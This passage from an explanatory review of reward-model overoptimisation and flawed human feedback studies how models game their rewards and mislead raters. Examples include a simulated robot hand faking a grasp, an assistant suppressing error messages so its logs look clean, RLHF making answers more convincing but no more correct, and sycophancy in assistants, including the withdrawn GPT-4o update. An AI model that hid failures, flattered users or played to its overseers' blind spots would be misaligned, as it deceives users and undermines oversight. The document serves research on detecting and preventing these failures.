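The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others. If a fraction p of those responses are relevant, the policy can at most find the best of roughly 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the maximum gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 100 times as many allow at most 5.2. In the smaller case, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 8.7 brings no further gain.

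To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. For each trained model, they found the amount of best-of-n sampling that gave the highest true score. For the smallest models, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this amount and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to really tell them apart. Both fit much better than curves proportional to √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). For the two larger sizes, √(ln M) predicted significantly better than ln M when the labels were error-free. The fit was a little looser when the gold model made random Bradley–Terry errors, which changed about a third of the labels.

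The researchers selected among responses from a fixed model and didn't train any policies, so their results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does over a long run. The results do suggest that collecting more comparisons of the same kind is unlikely to allow much more optimisation.

Their proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each response its expected true score, given the comparisons. A response unlike anything in the data gets an average score. If the mathematical model is correct, more optimisation against this reward model never lowers the expected true score, even though it makes errors on individual responses. A reward model that leads to a decline must therefore give some unfamiliar outputs higher scores than the evidence justifies, as the simulated robots' rewards did for spinning arms and misplaced spoons.

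### When errors have no limit

The example of a million answers contains a single enormous error. Whether real reward models make such errors depends partly on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normally distributed error is.

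Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as one likes to the starting model in KL divergence. For example, suppose the reward model's error exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that makes them occur once in 100,000 responses raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. The other 99,999 responses are the same as before. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The developer sees much higher reward and almost no movement from the starting model, but the outputs are no more useful. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart.

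If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200. The penalty therefore does constrain the system when errors are light-tailed.

But the researchers also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then gradually removing the KL penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. Kwa's related result, given in a comment on Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue, is that simply selecting outputs with extremely high scores also makes true value grow without limit if it has heavier tails than the error, because extremely high scores are then mostly due to extremely high value. The error can be unlimited in these cases, so the 2e condition is sufficient for good results but not necessary.

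Another commenter on the dialogue objected to the assumption that X is independent of V. If U and V are unrelated functions and X is defined as their difference, X depends on V by construction. The output that maximises U will then usually have a large X and an unremarkable V. The commenter thought a badly wrong reward model behaves this way outside the training data, where it loses any connection with true value. Kwa agreed that independence was probably the weakest part of the argument. He defended separating value from error when the reward model leaves out some component of value or adds something irrelevant, such as a way to trick the overseer. He also thought that a reward model trained to approximate V would share real features with it.

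The objection matters most when an output has limited length. In a 200-word answer, more flattery leaves less room for advice, so flattery raises the error and lowers the true value. Selecting for a high score could then reduce true value even if every error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. Their negative theorem doesn't assume independence, so the objection weakens only the reassuring results.

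They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found no extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

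This is moderate evidence that heavy tails aren't the usual cause of overoptimisation, at least in reward models of that size and period. The researchers measured the tails of the scores, not the errors, but light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors were heavy-tailed. Even where heavy tails exist, training might not find the policies the theorem describes, because they are one family of high-scoring policies among many. A learning algorithm might raise true value and error together.

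### Which remedies work?

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, and the evidence suggests that it limits damage but doesn't raise the best true score the policy can reach. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, but it produced a larger gap between learned and true scores. Lambert contradicts this finding in his textbook, where he states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues did warn that their result could depend heavily on the training settings.

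A developer who relies on early stopping also needs to know when quality has peaked. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and monitored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. This check is easy to run, but it can't detect an error that both reward models share. If jargon is slightly more common among preferred answers in the whole dataset, both models will probably reward it.

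Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, have the same weakness. Averaging worked in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid because the networks made different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of language-model reward models and concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Suppose five reward models score the million answers, and one gives the worthless answer 100 while the other four give it 0. Its average is 20, still higher than any good answer's score. Taking the lowest of the five scores would solve the problem, but only because the other four models score the answer correctly.

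Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimistic scoring, which gives outputs lower scores when the evidence about them is weak. This directly addresses the fault that separates a real reward model from the ideal one in Aouad and colleagues' proof. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method has a guarantee when the data cover the best output well. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version roughly halved failures on jailbreaks with little loss of helpfulness, but it dealt with disagreement among raters rather than unfamiliar outputs. Pessimistic scoring also gives low scores to excellent answers of an unfamiliar kind. And it works only if the reward model's estimated uncertainty is high where its scores are unreliable, so it won't correct a model that is confidently wrong about jargon.

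Collecting new labels during training addresses the problem directly, because if the policy starts writing the worthless answer every time, the first person to rate it will expose the error. Christiano and colleagues' experience with Pong is direct evidence that this helps. For language models, Gao and colleagues calculate the gain from dividing training into k rounds and retraining the reward model on new labels after each. If α and β stay the same, the final true score rises by β × d × ln k. With β at 0.2 and d at 10, four rounds add 2.8 points compared with one. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. The gain comes only from reducing the term that makes quality fall, so the policy would still improve by less than the reward model predicts.

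New labels are expensive, and each round corrects only the mistakes the policy has found so far. If there are hundreds of ways to write a harmful answer that the reward model overrates, the policy could move from one to another for many rounds. The labels must also come from people who can recognise a bad answer.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit without new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, pauses training after every 100,000 samples and retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighting each comparison by how much more likely its two responses have become under the current policy. The reward model should then be most accurate about the kind of response the policy now writes. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

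The results look strong. An 8-billion-parameter reward model again rated the responses in place of people. The table gives the share of responses it rated above the reference answers in each dataset.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, with two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
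| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing the reference point of the KL penalty, without correcting the reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

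The weights were also nearly equal. Extreme weights make estimates noisy, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A pair of responses that had become a million times as likely then counted at most about 1.4% more than before. The remaining difference of about four percentage points could come from this small correction, from the retraining itself, or partly from chance, since results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds.

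Another limit of reweighting is that it only makes better use of comparisons that already exist. If nobody has rated a response like the worthless answer, there is no comparison to give more weight to, whatever the settings.

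## How do human ratings differ from what the raters want?

A reward model that predicted every rating correctly would also reproduce the raters' mistakes. Occasional random mistakes do little harm, because the better answer still wins most of its comparisons. Systematic mistakes recur in the same kind of case, so more ratings only measure them more precisely. If contractors judge medical advice by its tone, they will prefer a reassuring answer about ibuprofen whether there is one contractor or a thousand.

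Raters can make systematic errors for several reasons. They may not see everything that matters, or may lack the time or knowledge to judge what they see. They may be swayed by presentation, including whether an answer agrees with them, or be mistaken or undecided about what is good for them. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second camera angle helps a rater who can't see the whole scene, but not one who can't follow a proof.

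### The robot hand

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Because the videos gave few clues about depth, the raters sometimes approved when the hand was between the camera and the ball and only appeared to be grasping it. The policy learned to place the hand there instead of grasping the ball.

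Even a reward model that perfectly copied the raters' judgements would have given the fake grasp a high score. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This changed the ratings themselves, and the developers had to know what the raters were missing to do it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their rater sees only part of what a policy does, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the policy by its expected score under that belief:

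apparent score = sum, over everything that might have happened, of (probability the rater assigns to it) × (its true score)

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with apparent scores in place of true ones. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, unlimited comparisons reveal the apparent scores up to an additive constant. Training then recovers the rating rule in the most demanding sense, but the policy learns to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

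In the main example, an AI assistant installs two programs, and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing the first program earns 1 point, and a failed attempt to install the second loses 5. Suppose the rater would also deduct 5 points for hiding an error. The table compares a trusting rater, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a log without errors conceals a failure, with a suspicious rater, who thinks the chance is 60%.

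| What happened to the second program | Error in the log? | True score | Apparent score, trusting rater | Apparent score, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed | Yes | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | No | −9 | 0 | −5 |
| Assistant didn't try | No | 1 | 0 | −5 |

The trusting rater scores the hidden failure 4 points above the visible one, although it is really 5 points worse. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to suppress them. With these numbers, the incentive to suppress errors disappears once the rater's suspicion exceeds 50%. Lang and colleagues simulated a rater and found that the learned behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

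Suspicion also causes errors, because the suspicious rater gives −5 to an assistant that did nothing wrong. Lang and colleagues give an example with another installation task, in which the ordinary log shows nothing when the second program installs successfully. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces pages of text the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that no log entry means success, the assistant learns to produce the long log.

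The paper defines these two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. A rater's overestimation error is how much the apparent score exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is how much it falls short.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy has a higher apparent score and a higher average overestimation error than the best policy. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
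- **Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower true score and a lower average underestimation error. It gives up something of value to make its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are different, meaning that neither is optimal by the other's standard. On average, for any policy,

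apparent score − true score = overestimation error − underestimation error

Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent score and lowers the true score. The apparent score minus the true score therefore rises, so the overestimation error must increase or the underestimation error must decrease.

If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, their errors would cancel on average and the problem would disappear. But training keeps changing the policy, so a rater who learned to trust clean logs when assistants rarely hid errors could be badly wrong about an assistant that training has taught to hide them.

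### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand example to suggest a remedy. If developers know that a rater mistakenly believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the rater's approval as a reward for holding the ball. The rating is then useful evidence of what the rater wants.

Lang and colleagues worked out what developers could learn from a rater's comparisons if they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The comparisons would then determine the true scores up to a constant and what the paper calls the ambiguity, which is any change to the true scores that leaves all the apparent scores the same. In the task with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so developers can learn only a weighted average of the two outcomes'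 scores from the ratings. A reward function could give an extremely high score to success with suppression and still fit every choice, and a policy trained on it would learn to suppress errors. The task with the long log has no such ambiguity.

The researchers tested the idea in four versions of these tasks, again with a simulated rater. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted an ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

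Lang and Forré assume that people judge outputs by a limited set of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw, since real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The true score is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the rating applies the same weights to the features the rater believes are present. If developers know those beliefs, they can try to work out the weights from the ratings.

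The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the rater perceived in the outputs they rated. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing ratings. For example, if developers know that two features always have equal and opposite weights, they can work out one from the other.

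The paper's example concerns security flaws in code. In a simplified version, a rater gives 2 points to a working program without noticing that it has a flaw. Developers can infer that a working program is worth 2 points, but not how the rater values flaws, because a reward function that adds 8 points for each flaw fits the rating as well as one that deducts 8. If the rater then notices a flaw in another working program and gives it −6, developers can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 8 points. They can then correct the first program's score to −6, which the rater would have given it if they had noticed the flaw.

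So raters don't have to be right every time, as long as they sometimes recognise each thing that matters. But developers need to know that the first program had a flaw and that the rater missed it. This is feasible when an expert can check a sample of a contractor's work, but much harder when the best available experts are making the mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest that future experiments could use a language model's internal representations to estimate both the features and the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores.

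### Raters short of time or knowledge

Raters can see an entire output and still misjudge it. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks whose answers they can check independently. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses questions about reading passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers recruited people with relevant expertise through universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers that a language model gave before and after RLHF training.

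Comparing approval with correctness shows whether training improved the answers or only made them more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and raters approve every correct answer. If they approve 40% of the wrong answers before training and 60% afterwards, overall approval rises from 70% to 80% although accuracy stays at 50%.

The researchers also measured the false positive rate, which is how often people accept a wrong answer as correct. They used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model answers correctly can't affect the comparison. They found that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks. Lang and Forré cite this as evidence that raters with limited time or competence can overestimate how well a model performs.

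Raters' error rate can rise during training even if they keep rating in the same way, because training can lead the policy towards the kinds of wrong answer they miss. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too optimistic. For example, reviewers who check whether a program runs, but not whether it handles unusual inputs, will make more errors if more of the programs they see fail only on unusual inputs.

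### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

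All five assistants had been trained using human feedback, but that doesn't prove the feedback caused the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicted people's choices from these features. It predicted about 71% of choices correctly on new pairs, roughly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

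Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. In a separate test, people compared well-written responses that confirmed a user's misconception with responses that corrected it. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but not reliably.

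The 15,000 comparisons don't show whether the raters were making a mistake, because agreeing with a user who is right is usually good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also classifying whether each user's claim was valid. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 responses, its judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The paper then compares the preferred and rejected responses in three public datasets.

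| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Preferred response agreed more, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, and much of it appears where agreement was appropriate. But the last column, calculated from their figures, shows that part of the apparent weakness comes from ties. When one response agreed more than the other, people in two of the datasets 59% of the time chose the one that agreed more.

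When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters' preferences varied widely between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points (compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims). Raters in Anthropic's data favoured the more agreeable response by only 3.4 points, and those in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

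The raters' situations may explain some of this variation. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. Anthropic's contractors chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister may be more likely to reward support than a contractor reading about a stranger's. The datasets also differ in their conversations and in the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of personal involvement.

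The two studies suggest that a preference for agreement exists but depends on who is rating and what they are rating. Ratings aren't the only possible cause of sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a profile of the user right before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points without further training.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

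The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to placing too much weight on short-term feedback.

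OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, further user feedback and other monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

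The trial was a poor check on the training signal because both depended on users' immediate reactions. People who click thumbs-up when a chatbot endorses a rash decision will probably also prefer that chatbot in a brief trial. The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as it should, which was closer to the intended criterion.

This is good evidence that ratings from real users can reward the wrong behavior, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal.

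### Can choices reveal which judgements are mistakes?

It is harder to agree on when someone is mistaken about their own good than on what a rater got wrong about a faked grasp or a faulty program. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) collects evidence that such judgements are unstable. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The order of survey questions can change the values that people report. When psychologists asked people which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, the participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

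Paul Christiano, who led the Atari experiments, argues in a blog post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that no amount of data on how a person behaves is enough by itself to sort out their mistakes. Even if we knew what the person would do in every possible situation, we would still need a way to tell what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove a version of this claim. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed. The contractor who picks the reassuring ibuprofen answer 73% of the time could fit any of these descriptions:

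| What the contractor wants | How the contractor chooses |
|---|---|
| Safe advice | Mistakes a confident tone for accuracy |
| Reassuring advice | Usually picks what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks reassuring answers out of habit |
| Harmful advice | Pursues the opposite of what they want, and mistakes a confident tone for accuracy |

All four descriptions can predict the same choices in every comparison, so collecting more comparisons can't distinguish them. This ambiguity is worse than those Skalse and colleagues found, most of which don't affect which policy is best. Here, for any policy a developer chooses, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

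Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Describing a contractor who wants nothing and acts from habit takes almost no further information, so this description is one of the simplest. The sensible description also has to specify how strong the bias towards a confident tone is and when it applies. The contractor who wants harmful advice is nearly as simple to describe as the one who wants safe advice, because the program only has to reverse both the reward function and the planner.

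The proofs apply only to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with informal supporting arguments, that the sensible description is more complex than the simplest ones. Even if that conjecture is false, the reversed description is still a problem, because a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

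The theorem leaves open the possibility of learning what people want. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They hope that developers could supply a few such assumptions and infer the rest from data.

The earlier draft *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) discusses a study in which an algorithm inferred simulated people's tastes and biases reasonably well from their routes around a small town. The town had vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and donut shops, and someone might set out for a vegetarian café but give in to temptation when passing a donut shop. The algorithm could recognise this as a lapse because it considered only six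 kinds of planner, including one with that weakness and none that pursued the opposite of what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann find the algorithm's success unsurprising given such a restricted set of planners.

For many ratings, it may be enough to assume that people's choices are a better guide to what they want when they know more. If the contractor prefers the cautious answer after a pharmacist explains the risk to the kidneys, then on this assumption the contractor wanted safe advice and the earlier choice was a mistake. Giving raters more information could also expose a faked grasp or a hidden error message. It helps less when a user gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan. The user might still enjoy the praise after learning that the plan is bad, so the developer would have to decide whether the rating should reflect that enjoyment or the user's interest in keeping their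 savings.

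## Does a model trained on flawed ratings learn the flaws?

Training on a contractor's ratings of medical advice could produce a network that predicts the contractor's ratings, and so gives the reassuring answer about ibuprofen a high score. But it could also produce a network that evaluates the advice itself, using what it learned about drugs in pretraining. The ratings would then determine only which qualities the network scores, namely safety and usefulness.

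The predictor matches the contractor's rating rule, including its mistakes, while the judge of advice comes closer to the intended criterion. Both rank answers in the same order wherever the contractor is right, so a test can distinguish them only where the contractor is wrong.

With unlimited ratings and a perfect fit, training produces a reward model that predicts the human ratings, including their flaws. The model can therefore improve on the ratings only if it fits them imperfectly in a way that reduces those flaws.

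### Apples, bribes and cameras

Paul Christiano's 2015 post *Two kinds of generalization* contrasts the two outcomes in software that learns to label videos from human labels. One version predicts which label a person would choose. The other connects descriptions with videos in roughly the way a person's brain does. Both label a video of an apple "apple", but they can differ on a video that shows only text offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. If people would take the money, the predictor labels the video "apple", while the other version labels it as a video of text. A powerful search for the video that the predictor scores highest as "apple" would turn up bribes, threats and tricks.

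In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that then included Christiano, turned this contrast into a research problem. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever is happening. The system's internal state contains information about the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it. ARC asks how to train a second component, the reporter, to reveal that information when someone asks.

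The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people have already answered, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. A reporter called the direct translator converts the system's internal information into terms people understand. Another, the human simulator, predicts what the cameras will show and answers as a person watching the footage would. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the worry that searching for any workable mapping between the system's concepts and a person's will find the human simulator.

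Removing every mistake from the training answers wouldn't ensure that a model learns to tell the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that when the answers contain no mistakes, telling the truth and saying what the questioner believes fit the data equally well. When the answers do contain mistakes, a model that says what the questioner believes (a "human simulator") fits them better than one that tells the truth.

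ARC looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so a counterexample shows that a method can fail, not that it usually will. The problem also requires the network to have information that the rater lacks. A reward model given the same misleading camera view of the robot hand as the raters may have no better information than they do, but a language model trained on pharmacology textbooks has better information than the contractor's impression of tone.

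### Which function is simpler?

People often expect training to find the simplest function that fits the data. This is a common reason for optimism that a model won't learn the flaws in its ratings, because judging an answer sounds simpler than predicting a person's judgement of it. The predictor needs a model of the person as well as some understanding of the subject.

However, a short description of the ratings has to account for the raters' systematic mistakes. Suppose people compare 30,000 pairs of answers. In 95% of the pairs, they choose the better answer 88% of the time. The other 5% are about medicines, and in these a confident tone leads them to choose the worse answer 73% of the time. A network that always favours the better answer by the same margin can reach an average loss of 0.424, while one that also allows for the effect of tone can reach 0.378. Over the whole dataset, this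 difference shortens the description of the ratings by about 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of text. A learner that minimises the total description length will therefore include the effect of tone if describing that effect takes fewer than about 2,000 bits.

If the mistake affected only ten pairs, describing it would save about 14 bits, and the learner would do better to ignore it. So this kind of simplicity favours copying mistakes that are frequent and easy to describe. Yudkowsky relies on the same point when he claims that the best explanation of human answers predicts people's systematic errors.

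A network could copy this mistake without containing a model of the rater. It might score the quality of advice and add a bonus for a confident tone in answers about medicines. That network would repeat the raters' known error, but it wouldn't necessarily score an answer higher for offering the rater money, because the bonus applies only to tone. A full model of the rater would also predict errors that don't appear in the training data.

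The result also depends on what counts as simple. Christiano suggested that a search for the shortest program would tend to find a predictor of the human, while a search for the smallest circuit would tend to find the other kind of labeller. A plausible reason is that a short program can run long enough to simulate a person in detail, whereas a circuit needs extra components for each step of the simulation. Neural networks do a limited amount of computation for each word they read, so they are more like circuits in this respect. But gradient descent doesn't search for the smallest network, and it starts from the pretrained one.

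ARC's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is both simpler and faster than the direct translator. If an AI system's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take more work than imitating a person who watches the footage. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, on the theory that a direct translator's answers vary with hidden facts that a simulator ignores. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible given the footage, and then describes it. Its answers vary as much as the proposal requires but are no more truthful.

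Pretraining could help a reward model learn either to judge answers well or to reproduce raters' errors. A language model may already know enough from pretraining to judge an answer, but the training text also contains a great deal about how people are fooled, flattered and persuaded. Wentworth, arguing on behalf of a pessimistic character in an online debate, claimed that pretraining therefore makes raters' predictable errors easier to exploit. Neither argument gives a reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other. Training can also produce neither result, as when Clymer and colleagues' reward models often preferred whichever response read more like ordinary internet text.

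### Random errors and regular errors

People who doubt that flawed ratings are a serious problem sometimes cite experiments in which neural networks learn well from mostly wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added noisy labels to a fixed set of clean ones and trained networks to recognise images. With 100 noisy labels for every clean one, a network still recognised handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

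The researchers drew each noisy label at random from all ten digits, so about one in ten was right by chance. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, an image of a 1 gets 21 labels. On average, three of them are "1" and each of the other nine digits appears twice. Most of the labels are wrong, but the right label is still more common than any single wrong one.

Rolnick and colleagues think that random errors roughly cancel out. Each training step averages the updates computed from a batch of examples. Updates from random labels point in many directions, while those from the slight surplus of correct labels consistently point in the same one. Larger batches made the networks more robust to label noise, which supports this explanation. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, extra noise didn't reduce accuracy.

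Cancelling noise takes a lot of data, though. With ten noisy labels per clean one, a network needed 22,000 labels to reach 90% accuracy, including 2,000 clean ones. With 50 noisy labels per clean one, it needed 510,000 labels, including 10,000 clean ones.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for noise that makes every wrong label equally likely. With K possible labels and unlimited data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the proportion of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 90% for classifying the ten digits and 50% for comparing two answers, since a comparison has only two possible labels.

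Even below that limit, random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. Suppose people choose the better answer 90% of the time, but a faulty form reverses one choice in five at random. The better answer then wins 74% of the recorded choices. The model still scores it higher, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0.

Systematic errors can make a reward model rank the worse answer higher. The contractor might choose the better answer in 90% of comparisons overall but the worse one in 73% of medical comparisons. The wrong answer is then the more common label in medicine, so a network that can distinguish medical comparisons from the rest can lower its loss by learning to prefer the wrong answer there. If the network cannot distinguish them, the mistakes look like random noise and are outweighed by the other comparisons.

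Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which some wrong digits were more common than others, including those that networks most easily confuse with the right digit. They kept 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy was similar to that with uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. Wentworth reads their chart as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two were equally common, as one would expect if the network chose between them at random. They did not test a wrong label that was more common than the right one.

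Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, saw these results as evidence against Yudkowsky. He argued that labelling many 1s as 7s is a regular, easily described error, yet it hardly affected accuracy. Wentworth replied that the network had probably learned the error anyway. If 20% of the 1s were labelled "7", the network would assign about a 20% chance to "7" when shown a 1, but an accuracy test counts only the most likely label. He predicted that accuracy would fall to nearly zero once the wrong label became more common than the right one.

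A reply to Wentworth noted that accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, falls steadily as label noise increases, even while the right label remains the most common. His explanation doesn't predict that fall. It might happen because the noise doesn't fully cancel out during training, since Rolnick and colleagues removed a similar decline for handwritten digits by simulating an infinite batch. But the fall doesn't affect his main point, because the experiments don't show that a network would ignore a mistake that raters make most of the time.

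### Weak supervisors and strong students

To find out whether a network can do better than a systematically mistaken supervisor, researchers need answers that are more reliable than the supervisor's. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, solved this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model as the supervisor. They used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining spanned seven orders of magnitude of computing power, and followed three steps:

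1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
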